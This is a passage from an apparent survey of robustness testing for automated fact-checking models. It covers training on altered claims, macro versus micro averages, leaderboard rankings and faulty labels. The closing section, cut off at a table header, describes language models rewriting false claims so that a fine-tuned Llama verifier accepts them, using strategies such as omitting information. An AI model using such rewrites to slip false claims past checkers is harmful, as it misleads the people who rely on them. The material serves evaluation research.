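Aarnes and Setty also trained six versions of Qwen3-8B, each on all but one of the six kinds of change. The table shows how each version handled the kind left out of its training. For comparison, it also includes results for the untrained model, which produced few unusable answers when given two worked examples in its prompt, and for the model trained on all six kinds.

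| Change | Version of the claim | Untrained, two examples (%) | Change left out (%) | Change included (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Made false | 12.44 | 13.43 | 100.00 |
| Negative value | Made false | 28.85 | 67.31 | 98.08 |
| Random value | Made false | 90.61 | 93.98 | 99.54 |
| Digits to words | Made false | 73.21 | 62.04 | 96.30 |
| Digits to words | Still true | 82.94 | 93.06 | 91.20 |
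| Range | Made false | 84.78 | 95.26 | 95.79 |
| Range | Still true | 79.56 | 65.79 | 93.16 |
| Approximation | Made false | 88.72 | 97.84 | 95.68 |
| Approximation | Still true | 73.33 | 53.96 | 89.21 |

Training on the other five changes had almost no effect on masked claims. The model trained without masked examples called only 13.43% of masked claims false, although it scored at least 95% on every other label-flipping change. This is unsurprising if the low score reflects a disagreement over how to label a blank, because none of the other changes train a model to call a claim false when a number is missing.

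Models did much better on false claims with ranges and approximations, but they also rejected many true ones. A model that had never seen an altered claim with a range rejected 95% of the false claims with a range and 34% of the true ones. For approximations, 46% of the true claims were rejected. Aarnes and Setty describe approximations as redundant in training and say that the gains extend to unseen changes, on the basis of the results for false claims. But the models had become more likely to reject claims that write a number in an unfamiliar way, which raises the score on false claims whether or not the model compares the values.

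Averaging the true and false versions corrects for this. For approximations, the average is 81% for the untrained model, 76% after training without them and 92% after training with them. For ranges, the figures are 82%, 81% and 94%, and for digits written as words, 78%, 78% and 94%. In all three cases where both versions exist, training on the change itself did much better than a short prompt, but training only on other changes did no better.

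Negative values may be an exception. The score rose from 29% to 67% without any negative values in training, but the test has few claims with negative values and none that stay true after being altered. The model could have learned to compare signs or to reject odd-looking numbers.

A model trained on only one kind of change can learn to reject altered claims even when they are true. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on random replacements, which are always false, rejected 94% of the false ranges but accepted only 18% of the true ones. Altered training data therefore needs both edits that preserve the label and edits that flip it, in similar wording, so that the model can't learn to predict the label from the edit itself.

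### Transfer to other languages and datasets

Some of the benefit carried over from English to Spanish. The model trained on all six changes saw no Spanish claims in training, but it detected 97% of the Spanish claims that an edit had made false, compared with 74% for the untrained model. Accuracy on claims that stayed true rose only from 79.0% to 79.6%. On the original claims that both models answered in a usable form, the trained model was about two points more accurate, so the gain in robustness did not reduce raw accuracy. The size of the gain is uncertain because the untrained model gave so many unusable answers. This test did not include masked claims.

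The same training did not clearly improve accuracy on numerical claims from AVeriTeC. On original and altered claims combined, the untrained model scored 95.3% and the trained one 93.2%. When Aarnes and Setty compared only the claims both models answered, the difference shrank to 1.1 points and was not statistically significant. In practice, training helped because the trained model always gave a usable verdict, while the untrained one failed to do so for 37.5% of the claims.

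Training on altered claims made the model much worse at handling cases where the number changed in the evidence instead of the claim. After training on altered QuanTemp claims, the model judged both sentences correctly in 54% of VitaminC's pairs of supporting and refuting sentences, down from 84%. It wrongly accepted the refuting sentence as support in 31.5% of pairs, up from 8.4%. For example, it accepted that a film had "grossed more than $25 million" when the evidence gave $24.9 million. The model seems to have learned to check whether two numbers are close, which works for most altered QuanTemp claims but fails when a claim sets a limit.

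A prompt that explained this error raised the score only to 69%. This may be partly because the trained model gave only a verdict even when told to reason step by step, while the untrained one wrote several hundred tokens (word fragments) of reasoning for each claim.

Training on VitaminC raised the share of VitaminC pairs judged correctly to 97%, but that model was right on only 79% of the original QuanTemp claims. This large loss of accuracy probably comes from specialising in another dataset with much shorter evidence, not from robustness itself. A model trained on both datasets judged 97% of the VitaminC pairs correctly. It was also right on 96.4% of the original QuanTemp claims, slightly more than the model trained on QuanTemp alone.

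### Training on negations and hedges

Dhole and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini either on ordinary FEVER 2.0 claims or on the same claims plus versions altered by AdvERSEM. The scores below combine their published results by kind of change. The AdvERSEM-Test rows pool the claims, while the two AVeriTeC rows give each type of change equal weight.

| Test claims | No training | Ordinary claims | Ordinary and altered claims |
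|---|---|---|---|
| Raw FEVER 2.0 | 0.821 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| AdvERSEM-Test, label-preserving | 0.850 | 0.883 | 0.892 |
| AdvERSEM-Test, label-flipping | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.822 |
| Automatically altered AVeriTeC, label-preserving | 0.786 | 0.830 | 0.788 |
| Automatically altered AVeriTeC, label-flipping | 0.395 | 0.385 | 0.597 |

Ordinary training improved raw accuracy and the score on label-preserving changes, but it did not improve the overall score on label-flipping changes. The score rose from 0.65 to 0.82 on claims with an added "not" and fell from 0.70 to 0.55 on claims with a weakening word such as "hardly", a difference of only three claims in each case. Adding altered claims to the training data then raised the micro average on AdvERSEM-Test from 0.793 to 0.864, or 14 more correct verdicts out of 200, about 13 of them on claims whose label had flipped.

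Raw accuracy rose from 0.885 to 0.897 at the same time, but that is a difference of one claim in a test set of 78. In another table by Dhole and colleagues, accuracy was 0.897 with ordinary training and 0.863 with altered claims added. Training with altered claims reached 0.897 only when they chose more of the types that were hardest for the model. The tables suggest that adding altered claims made little difference to raw accuracy.

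Training on altered claims may improve raw accuracy when labelled data is scarce. With a third of the FEVER 2.0 training claims, GPT-4o mini scored 0.800 after ordinary training and 0.829 with altered claims added. With half of the training claims, it scored 0.859 and 0.883. Each gain amounts to about two more claims judged correctly.

Ordinary training can improve a verifier's score on label-flipping changes. Training Llama 3.1 8B on unaltered FEVER 2.0 claims raised its score on these changes in AdvERSEM-Test from about 0.51 to 0.72, and adding altered claims raised it only to 0.74. The opposite happened with Qwen3-8B on numerical claims. One possible reason is that contestants wrote the FEVER 2.0 claims to make verifiers fail, so the unaltered claims already contain some of the difficulties that altered claims are meant to add.

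The gain for GPT-4o mini was much smaller on the automatically altered FEVER claims, where the micro average rose from 0.601 to 0.625. Faulty labels among the automatically flipped claims could explain some of the difference, since a verifier that learns to interpret negations correctly is marked wrong when the label is faulty.

On automatically altered AVeriTeC claims, the model trained with altered FEVER claims did much better on label-flipping changes than the one trained on ordinary claims. But it scored lower on five of the six label-preserving changes, and on average lost the four points that ordinary training had gained. This is a trade-off between two kinds of robustness, as Tramèr and colleagues would predict. The results don't show whether there is also a trade-off between robustness and raw accuracy, because Dhole and colleagues don't report raw accuracy for these two models on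 AVeriTeC.

The gain on label-flipping changes is also hard to interpret because the same automatic procedure produced the training and test claims. The model may partly have learned the procedure's mistakes, such as the rule that adding "The general public doubts that" always reverses a claim's label. The improvement on the hand-corrected AdvERSEM-Test is better evidence, although that set uses the same types of change as the training data. The experiment did not test any model on a type of negation that was missing from its training data.

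In a separate run, Dhole and colleagues trained Llama on AVeriTeC itself. Adding altered claims to the training data raised its average over the 11 graph-based changes from 0.587 to 0.690 and lowered its raw accuracy from 0.817 to 0.800, a drop of about two claims in 120.

### Misspelled claims in training and in prompts

The changes in FactEval preserve each claim's label, so Tsipras and colleagues' argument applies more directly to them. Mamta and Cocarascu retrained BERT on FEVER's training claims together with altered copies, apparently once for each kind of change. They left Mistral as it was and added six altered examples to the six ordinary ones in its prompt.

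| Change | BERT before (%) | BERT retrained (%) | Mistral, ordinary examples (%) | Mistral, altered examples added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEET, 25% | 51.67 | 78.96 | 51.72 | 64.18 |
| LEET, 50% | 48.65 | 77.12 | 42.98 | 51.08 |
| Phonetic respelling, 50% | 64.00 | 78.56 | 78.04 | 76.95 |
| Look-alikes, 50% | 70.87 | 75.93 | 69.65 | 70.88 |
| Character swaps | 71.94 | 71.85 | 74.63 | 76.34 |
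| Character deletions | 75.46 | 76.07 | 78.21 | 74.64 |

Retraining raised BERT's accuracy by 27 to 28 points on LEET, 15 points on heavy phonetic respelling, and three to five points on look-alike characters. Raw accuracy fell from 94.0% to between 93.0% and 93.9%, depending on the change, a small loss of the kind Tsipras and colleagues describe. The gain on LEET outweighs this loss if more than about 3% of claims are written in LEET.

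Training on altered claims did not help BERT with character swaps, possibly because random swaps produce new misspellings each time. LEET replaces letters according to a fixed list, and the phonetic spellings come from a dictionary, so BERT can learn in training what many of those altered forms stand for. Mamta and Cocarascu don't report whether a model retrained on LEET also handles typos better.

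Adding altered examples to Mistral's prompt raised its accuracy on six of the 20 sets of altered claims and lowered it on the other 14. The six that improved were the ones where Mistral had originally scored lowest, including jumbled word order, where accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. For milder changes, the examples seem to have added noise without teaching the model anything useful.

The same prompts raised raw accuracy in 14 of the 20 cases, so the two scores often moved in opposite directions. For example, when the prompt included examples altered to contain contractions, Mistral's raw accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.4%, but its accuracy on claims with contractions fell from 81.9% to 80.7%. The rise in raw accuracy may come from the number of examples rather than the alterations, because the new prompt has 12 examples and the old one has six, and Mamta and Cocarascu did not test a prompt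 with 12 ordinary examples.

### Training for agreement across paraphrases

A different approach is to train a verifier to treat paraphrases of a claim as equivalent, instead of only adding them to its training data. *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeBERTa, a relatively small language model. Its paraphrases came from translating each document and claim into French, Spanish or Chinese and back.

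Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to give similar internal representations to different versions of the same document and claim. It also learned to separate claims about the same document that had opposite labels. For each comparison, the training penalty was

max(0, *s*⁻ − *s*⁺ + *α*),

where *s*⁺ is the similarity between two paraphrases, *s*⁻ is the similarity between two claims with opposite labels, and *α* is the margin by which *s*⁺ should exceed *s*⁻. In the second stage, the model learned to label claims as supported or unsupported in the usual way.

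With about 330 labelled examples, the model reached an average F1 score of 81.04 across 11 benchmarks. Without the first stage it scored 76.81, and adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples raised that only to 77.34. When Chen and colleagues replaced the opposite-label claims with randomly matched examples, the score was 76.15, so the gain depended on these claims. A model trained only to ignore differences in wording might also ignore differences that matter, and close comparisons between supported and unsupported claims could help prevent this.

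The improvement was uneven, since the first stage lowered the F1 score on the WiCE benchmark from 68 to 56. Chen and colleagues also set the model's decision threshold on each benchmark to maximise F1 for the "supported" label, which can favour a model that labels too many claims "supported".

These scores are all on published claims, so they show that training for consistency can raise performance on a raw set, at least when labelled examples are few. Chen and colleagues did not test the model on paraphrased or negated claims, so the results do not show whether it is more robust to rewording, as its training intended. A model with the same F1 scores could still ignore "not". Some of the training paraphrases may also have made this kind of error more likely, because Chen and colleagues kept every back-translation without checking whether a number or negation had changed.

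## How macro and micro averages change the result

A robustness score usually combines results for several kinds of altered claim. A macro average weights each kind equally, while a micro average weights each claim equally, so the two can rank the same verifiers in opposite orders.

### The two formulas

Suppose a test has *m* groups of claims, where a group may be a transformation type or a whole benchmark. The first group has *n*₁ claims and the verifier labels a share *s*₁ of them correctly, the second has *n*₂ claims and a score of *s*₂, and so on. Then

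macro average = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₘ) / *m*

micro average = (*n*₁*s*₁ + *n*₂*s*₂ + … + *n*ₘ*s*ₘ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₘ).

The numerator of the second formula is the number of correct verdicts, so the micro average is the share of all claims that the verifier labels correctly.

Take two verifiers and two benchmarks, one with 1,000 claims and one with 100.

| Verifier | Score on 1,000 claims | Score on 100 claims | Micro average | Macro average |
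|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.864 | 0.70 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

X labels 950 of the 1,100 claims correctly and Y labels 880, so X has the higher micro average. Y has the higher macro average because X's poor result on the small benchmark counts for half of its score. The micro average gives the large benchmark 91% of the weight, and the macro average gives it 50%. X scores higher whenever that weight is above 75%.

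The gap between a verifier's two averages equals the covariance between group size and score, divided by the mean group size. For X, the gap is 90/550, or 0.164. The averages agree if the groups are all the same size or if the verifier does equally well on large and small groups. A micro average well above the macro average means the verifier does worse on the small groups.

### Averages within a benchmark and across benchmarks

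Researchers can average the scores for different transformation types, such as hedging and negation, within one benchmark. They can also average across benchmarks, using one score from each. If they do both, they have to choose an averaging method at each level, so "macro average" is ambiguous unless they specify the groups.

Dhole and colleagues write that training on altered claims improved both averages "across all the 3 benchmarks". Their tables give a separate macro and micro average for each benchmark rather than pooling the three, so the groups are transformation types. Pooling would have given their hand-corrected benchmark, AdvERSEM-Test, little more than a tenth of the weight.

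Their results for GPT-4o mini after training on altered claims illustrate the calculation. The model's scores on the 11 types in AdvERSEM-Test were as follows.

| Type | Claims scored | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added topic | 20 | 19 | 0.950 |
| Added source | 20 | 18 | 0.900 |
| Added smaller event | 20 | 19 | 0.950 |
| Reversed structure | 20 | 17 | 0.850 |
| Hedge, same label | 20 | 18 | 0.900 |
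| Shifted focus | 20 | 16 | 0.800 |
| Scalar-adverb negation | 19 | 15 | 0.789 |
| Added "not" | 17 | 16 | 0.941 |
| Removed "not" | 3 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Weakening word | 20 | 16 | 0.800 |
| Doubting hedge | 20 | 16 | 0.800 |

The model got 172 of 199 claims right, a micro average of 0.864. The 11 scores add up to 9.347, which gives a macro average of 0.850. The published sizes add up to 200 claims, but one seems to have gone unscored, because a score of 0.789 matches 15 correct verdicts out of 19 and is not possible with 20.

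Only three claims have a removed "not", so one wrong verdict on them lowers that type's score by 33 points. This lowers the macro average by 3 points but the micro average by half a point. In the macro average, each of these three claims has almost seven times the weight of a claim from a type with 20 claims.

These three claims also explain most of the difference between untrained Llama 3.1 8B's macro average (0.652) and its micro average (0.680). Llama got one of the three right. Without that type, its macro average would be 0.684. The four untrained models rank in the same order under both averages.

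### A reversal on altered AVeriTeC claims

The choice of average does change a ranking on the AVeriTeC claims that Dhole and colleagues altered automatically. This set has 15 types of alteration, made up of the 11 above and four that replace names, dates or numbers directly in the sentence. Llama leads GPT-4o by 0.3 points on the macro average, while GPT-4o leads by 2.2 points on the micro average.

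| | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 8 label-preserving types | 0.777 | 0.834 |
| Mean of the 7 label-flipping types | 0.372 | 0.301 |
| Macro average of all 15 types | 0.588 | 0.585 |
| Micro average | 0.653 | 0.675 |

GPT-4o is better at keeping its verdict when the label stays the same. Both models are poor at changing their verdicts when the label flips, but Llama is better at it than GPT-4o. Based on the two means in the table, the models would tie if label-preserving changes had about 56% of the weight. These changes make up eight of the 15 types, so they have 53% of the weight in the macro average, which favors Llama. They have 66% in the published micro average, which favors GPT-4o.

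Label-preserving claims dominate the pool because the automatic label check discarded most of the negated ones. In AVeriTeC's training set, GPT-4o could add a topic to every claim, and 81% of the claims yielded a version that passed the check. It could add "not" to 85%, but only 7% yielded a version that passed. For scalar-adverb negations, the share fell from 100% to 34%. Label-flipping changes made up about 40% of the claims altered through the meaning graph before the check and 22% after it.

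The check determines how much each type of edit counts in the micro average, whether or not it discards the right claims. A type with few claims left after the check hardly affects the result, however common that kind of change may be in real claims. The micro average on this set therefore partly measures a verifier's performance on the edits that GPT-4o could easily make and approve.

The published sizes also contain apparent errors. Dhole and colleagues list 33 claims with an added "not", but all six models' scores on that type are multiples of one eighth, which suggests eight claims. The scores for removed negations fit three claims instead of the listed 81. For changed dates and numbers, the scores fit about 31 label-preserving claims and 10 label-flipping ones, instead of the listed 70 and 56. The published micro averages are weighted by the listed sizes, so they probably give these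 four types too much weight. With the sizes that fit the scores, Llama's micro average is about 0.669 and GPT-4o's is 0.706. The reversal remains, and GPT-4o's lead grows from 2.2 to 3.7 points.

Llama's lead on the macro average is much less secure. GPT-4o seems to have correctly judged one of the eight claims with an added "not", and Llama three. One more correct verdict on these claims would raise GPT-4o's macro average by 0.8 points and put it ahead of Llama.

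The macro average also depends on how researchers divide claims into types. Elsewhere in the paper, Dhole and colleagues treat adding and removing "not" as a single type. If they had done so here, GPT-4o would lead on the macro average too, by 0.590 to 0.588, even though no verdict would have changed. Splitting a type in two doubles its weight relative to the other types, and the definition of a macro average doesn't determine whether to use 15 types or 14.

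Two of the published tables give inconsistent results for the trained versions of Llama on this set, so these results need separate caution. The summary table gives macro averages of 0.599 after training on ordinary claims and 0.631 after adding altered ones, but the scores for individual types in the detailed table average 0.579 and 0.656. The untrained model's macro average was 0.588, so ordinary training raised it according to the summary table but lowered it according to the detailed table. Adding altered claims helped in both tables, by 3.2 points in the summary table and 7.7 in the detailed table.

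### Two training runs on altered numbers

Aarnes and Setty report micro averages in the experiment on numerical claims, which affects the comparison of the models they trained on all but one kind of change. The table shows how two of these models did on true claims that an edit had made false.

| Change | Claims | Trained without negative values (%) | Trained without digits to words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
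| Approximation | 139 | 98.56 | 97.84 |
| Digits to words | 216 | 98.15 | 62.04 |
| Range | 190 | 96.84 | 95.79 |
| Negative value | 52 | 67.31 | 100.00 |
| Masked | 216 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Random value | 216 | 97.69 | 98.61 |
| Micro average | 1,029 | 96.7 | 90.7 |
| Macro average | | 93.1 | 92.4 |

The model trained without negative values got 995 of the 1,029 claims right, and the model trained without number words got 933. They differ by six points on the micro average but only 0.7 on the macro average.

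Each model failed mainly on the kind of change it had not seen, and the two failed at similar rates. But the test has 52 claims with negative values and 216 with numbers written as words. The first model's 17 errors on negative values lowered its micro average by 1.7 points, while the second model's 82 errors on number words lowered its micro average by 8.0. The same errors lowered their macro averages by 5.4 and 6.3 points.

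The micro average therefore makes leaving out negative values look almost harmless. That is fair for this test set, where negative values make up 5% of the altered claims, but it would mislead someone who checks company results or growth figures, where a reversed sign is a serious and plausible error. The macro average better reflects what each model failed to learn.

The choice of average also affects the comparison of two commercial models. On the same claims, Aarnes and Setty report micro averages of 73.96% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 73.91% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, practically a tie. The macro averages of the models' six scores are 69.8% and 72.7%, so Gemini leads by almost three points, mostly because it did better on negative values. Gemini may also lead on the micro average, since weighting the six scores by the number of test claims gives about 72.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 73.7% for Gemini. The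 same calculation exactly reproduces the published averages for the untrained Qwen3 models, so the published figures for the two commercial models must come from a different weighting or contain an error.

### Unreadable answers

Aarnes and Setty leave out answers that don't follow the required format. When they pool the rest, each group's weight depends on how often the verifier answered in that format, so two verifiers tested on the same claims end up with differently weighted averages.

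On the Spanish test, untrained Qwen3-8B gave a readable verdict for 9,090 of 16,460 claims, counting both originals and altered versions. It answered 58% of the claims that were false before and after the edit, but only 24% of those that the edit turned from true to false. The second group makes up 4.4% of the test but only 1.9% of the answers that counted. The model did worst on this group, so excluding unreadable answers raised its overall score. The published score is 96.4%. Weighting each group by its share of the test, while keeping the model's accuracy on the claims it answered, lowers the score to about 95.6%.

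The trained model answered every claim and scored 97.4%, so its lead grows from 0.9 to 1.7 points. The lead was 2.3 points when Aarnes and Setty compared the two models only on the claims that both had answered, and 44 points when they counted unreadable answers as errors.

A macro average gives each group the same weight however many answers are missing. But each group's score is still based only on the claims the verifier answered, which may be the easier ones. Neither average corrects for this, so readers also need the number of missing answers in each group.

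Even then, whether an answer counts as missing can depend on the scoring program. In one experiment, Aarnes and Setty gave Qwen3-8B a prompt with an example of each kind of false number, and their program rejected 58% of its answers. Almost all of the rejected answers contained a verdict, usually followed by a paragraph of reasoning. When a more lenient program read these verdicts, the score on negative values rose from 48% to 73%.

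Aarnes and Setty report that the lenient program lowered accuracy on true claims that stayed true from 79.05% to 71.50%. These figures don't seem comparable, because the first matches the micro average of the three scores for approximations, number words and ranges, and the second matches their macro average. When both figures use the same average, the drop is 6.0 points instead of 7.6, from 77.5% to 71.5% (macro) or from 79.1% to 73.0% (micro). They mix the averages in a similar way for true claims made false, where they report a gain of 6.3 points. The gain is 8.0 points using macro averages and 5.7 using micro averages.

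### LLM-AggreFact

Researchers face the same choice when they combine whole benchmarks. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Language models wrote most of the claims, for instance in summaries of news articles or answers to questions. The collection now has 11 datasets and a public leaderboard.

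According to *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), the leaderboard scores a verifier on each dataset by balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. The overall score is the plain mean of the 11 balanced accuracies, so it is a macro average first across the two labels and then across the datasets.

Equal weighting matters a lot here because the datasets differ so much in size. The test set has 29,320 claims, of which 16,371 come from RAGTruth, the dataset added to the original ten. WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, has 358. In a pooled score, RAGTruth would have 56% of the weight and WiCE 1%, but each has 9% in the leaderboard's average.

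Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, a system that asks three language models questions about a claim and combines their answers. They report an average of 79.51, just above the 79.45 of nimble-v4-max, the best system on the leaderboard in November 2026. They also report scores for two of the three models, which they call Readers A and B, when each is used alone. Their published figures are enough to recalculate the results in two other ways.

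| System | Mean of 11 balanced accuracies (%) | Balanced accuracies weighted by number of claims (%) | Share of all claims labelled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 84.1 | Not published |
| Reader A alone | 77.9 | 81.0 | 86.3 |
| Reader B alone | 77.3 | 82.2 | 86.1 |
| Always "supported" | 50.0 | 50.0 | 77.9 |

Weighting the datasets by size puts nimble-v4-max ahead of GauntletScore by 1.3 points, mainly because it scores higher on RAGTruth (90.5 against 87.8). GauntletScore narrowly leads the leaderboard's average because of AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries that contains 2% of the claims. GauntletScore scores 76.5 on that set and nimble-v4-max scores 67.6. Without it, nimble-v4-max would lead the leaderboard's average by 0.8 points.

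The ranking also depends on what counts as a dataset. Two of the original sources, AggreFact and TofuEval, each contribute two of the 11 datasets. If the leaderboard averaged each of these pairs before taking the overall mean, nimble-v4-max would lead 80.3 to 80.2.

The comparison with Readers A and B reverses for a different reason. GauntletScore beats both under either weighting of the datasets, but each of them labels about 4% more of the pooled claims correctly. GauntletScore accepts fewer supported claims than either reader and rejects more unsupported ones, so it scores higher when the two labels have equal weight. It scores lower when every claim has equal weight, because about 78% of the claims are supported.

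Balanced accuracy is the better choice for this test, because a verifier that accepts every claim would score 78% on the pooled claims. But the pooled figure also matters to someone who has to review every rejected claim by hand. On RAGTruth alone, GauntletScore wrongly rejects about 2,300 supported claims, and Reader A about 1,100.

Equal weighting makes the average much more sensitive to some claims than to others. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so each one moves the leaderboard's average by 0.08 points, which is more than GauntletScore's lead over nimble-v4-max. A supported claim in RAGTruth has about 1/265 of that effect.

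### Macro F1 and rankings across benchmarks

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the labels within one set of claims. It is easy to confuse with a macro average over benchmarks or transformation types. A verifier that always answers "refuted" on two-label AVeriTeC has an F1 score of 0.83 for "refuted" and zero for "supported", so its macro F1 is 0.41. Its accuracy is 0.71 and its balanced accuracy is 0.50. None of these figures measures how the verifier performs on other benchmarks or on altered claims.

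Researchers can average macro F1 scores across benchmarks, which means averaging first over the labels in each benchmark and then over the benchmarks. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* for four benchmarks: AVeriTeC, SciFact (scientific claims written by experts), ClimateCheck (social-media posts about climate) and ClimateFEVER (climate claims checked against Wikipedia). They use "robust" to mean that a system works across subjects, and they did not alter any claims.

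SANCTUARY and AIC CTU were the two best systems in a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC. They had to find the evidence themselves, so their scores reflect retrieval as well as verification. For comparison, Usmanova and colleagues trained simpler models that take only the claim as input, including Longformer, a language model for long texts, and a logistic regression on word frequencies. Each cell below gives accuracy, then macro F1. The mean accuracies are calculated from the published scores.

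| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANCTUARY | 70.9 / 48.2 | 70.2 / 70.0 | 37.0 / 31.5 | 44.6 / 38.9 | 55.7 / 47.1 |
| AIC CTU | 60.6 / 37.1 | 56.6 / 48.2 | 39.7 / 28.7 | 45.2 / 33.6 | 50.5 / 36.9 |
| Longformer | 57.5 / 37.8 | 46.1 / 43.8 | 61.8 / 60.7 | 44.1 / 29.3 | 52.4 / 42.9 |
| Word frequencies | 55.2 / 37.1 | 42.7 / 39.6 | 60.2 / 59.5 | 39.6 / 36.8 | 49.4 / 43.2 |

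On both climate benchmarks, AIC CTU has higher accuracy than SANCTUARY but lower macro F1. Its F1 scores there are less even across the labels. Averaged over all four benchmarks, AIC CTU beats the word-frequency model by one point on accuracy but trails it by six points on macro F1.

A third measure, used in the 2025 competition that AIC CTU won, scores systems on their evidence as well as their verdicts. When Usmanova and colleagues applied it to AVeriTeC, AIC CTU got 0.536 and SANCTUARY 0.220, although SANCTUARY's verdicts were ten points more accurate.

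Scores also vary widely between benchmarks, which the overall means don't show. SANCTUARY has the best mean macro F1, but its scores range from 70.0 on SciFact to 31.5 on ClimateCheck, where both claim-only models score nearly twice as high. SciFact contains about 8% of the claims in the four datasets but has a quarter of the weight in the mean. The word-frequency model ranks second only because of ClimateCheck. Without that benchmark, its mean macro F1 would be 37.8, below AIC CTU's 39.7.

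The claim-only results are a reason not to treat the mean as a measure of verification. A model that never sees the evidence can't check a claim against it, so its high score on ClimateCheck must come from patterns in the claims. Poor retrieval also lowers the other systems' scores. When Usmanova and colleagues gave two Llama models the correct evidence instead of retrieved documents, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. A mean over benchmarks mixes these effects in proportions that depend on which benchmarks a study includes.

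### Which average to use

The micro average estimates how often a verifier will be right on claims drawn from the same mixture as the test. This is useful when the mixture resembles the claims the verifier will be used on, as it might if a fact-checking organisation drew a random sample from its inbox. The micro average is a poor choice for a test like AdvERSEM, where the mixture is a by-product of how the test was built, because the number of claims of each type depended on how many passed a filter.

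The macro average estimates how often a verifier will be right if someone picks a type of change at random and then a claim of that type. Few users encounter claims this way, but the macro average is more useful for finding weaknesses because strong results on a common type can't hide a failure on a rare one. It works best when the groups are distinct, each has a reasonable number of claims, and the researchers fixed the list before seeing any results.

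For transformed sets like these, the macro average is usually the better headline figure if no group is tiny. It still combines label-preserving and label-flipping changes, so the separate scores for each kind should appear beside it.

The most useful addition to an average is a table with the number of claims, correct verdicts and unreadable answers for each group. Readers can then calculate both averages or apply weights that match their own claims. For example, if a newsroom expects 90% of the altered claims it sees to keep their label, it can weight the mean for each kind of change accordingly and expect an accuracy of about 0.78 from GPT-4o and 0.74 from Llama. If it expects only half to keep their label, the figures are about 0.57 for both.

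Researchers should give counts as well as percentages. "One of 8" and "12.5%" describe the same score, but only the first shows how little evidence there is. Counts would also have made the errors in AdvERSEM's group sizes obvious, because no whole number of correct verdicts out of 33 gives 12.5%.

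## Wrong labels and small samples

A gap between accuracy and robustness can come from the test as well as from the verifier. If an altered claim has the wrong label, a correct verdict on it counts as an error. If the test is small, a few unusually easy or hard claims can move a score by several points. The tests of negation and hedging have the least reliable labels and some of the smallest samples.

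### Labels on altered claims

Dhole and colleagues had people check a sample of the claims that GPT-4o had altered. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fits a sample of this size.

| Kind of change | Claims checked | People agreed with the label | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving | 24 | 23 | 96% | 80% to 99% |
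| Label-flipping | 33 | 13 | 39% | 25% to 56% |

One reason for the difference is that when an edit is supposed to keep the label the same, the label is usually still correct if the edit fails, for example because GPT-4o barely changed the claim. A label-flipping edit has to reverse the claim completely, and if it only partly succeeds, the new label is wrong. GPT-4o also did both the editing and the automatic check, so a misreading during editing could pass the check.

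When only 39% of the claims in a two-label test are labelled correctly, a perfect verifier would score 0.39 and one that was always wrong would score 0.61. Bad labels could therefore explain most of GPT-4o's poor results on the automatically altered AVeriTeC claims. On the hand-corrected test, it was right on 57% of label-flipping claims and 89% of label-preserving ones. If every wrongly labelled claim is one where the edit failed to reverse the meaning, GPT-4o would get credit for 57% of the properly flipped claims and for only the 11% of the others that it misjudged, which gives a score of 0.29. Its actual mean score on the label-flipping types was 0.30.

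The automatically altered FEVER claims also show signs of bad labels. All seven verifiers in the detailed results scored zero on claims from which GPT-4o had removed a "not". There seem to have been only three such claims, but seven of eight verifiers got two of the three hand-corrected claims of this type right. Bad labels are a more likely explanation for the zeros than seven verifiers all failing completely.

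Dhole and colleagues say they made AdvERSEM-Test by hand because agreement on flipped labels was poor. They sometimes used a language model to help with the corrections. GPT-4o did better on most of the corrected claims.

| Label-flipping edit | GPT-4o, automatic FEVER set | GPT-4o, hand-corrected set |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar-adverb negation | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Added "not" | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Removed "not" | 0.00 | 0.67 |
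| Weakening word | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Doubting hedge | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The two sets contain different claims, and some groups are tiny, so the individual differences are uncertain. But it makes sense that hedges didn't improve, because revising a sentence can fix a clumsy negation but can't resolve a dispute over how to label a hedge that expresses doubt. Dhole and colleagues don't report whether other people agreed with the labels on the corrected set, so that set may also contain errors.

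### Rewrites that corrupt the claim

Labels can also go wrong when a language model rewrites a claim to fool a verifier, because the rewrite is supposed to keep the claim's meaning but may not. *AtomEval*, a method by Hongyi Cen, checks whether the rewrite still makes the original claim. It splits both versions into atomic facts, each with a subject, relation, object and optional modifier. For "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010", one fact might be that the film (subject) was made (relation) in 2010 (modifier).

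A program matches each fact in the rewrite to the most similar one in the original. If three of a fact's four parts match and the fourth differs, the rewrite is invalid. Changing 2010 to 2007 would fail this test, and it should, because the evidence gives 2007 and the change would make the false claim true. A rewrite that passes gets a score between 0 and 1, with deductions for losing original facts, contradicting itself or adding unrelated material. The deduction for copying facts from the evidence is smaller.

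To test the method, Cen had annotators read 420 rewrites of 100 false claims from FEVER. They judged 217 of the rewrites (52%) invalid. The most common fault that made a rewrite invalid was losing a core fact, followed by adding unrelated material.

The main experiment measured how often rewrites fooled a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on FEVER. It used only false claims that the verifier had classified correctly in their original form. The figures below are averages over five attack strategies, such as leaving out information or describing people indirectly.

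| Model that wrote the attacks | Attack success rate (%) | After removing invalid rewrites (%) |
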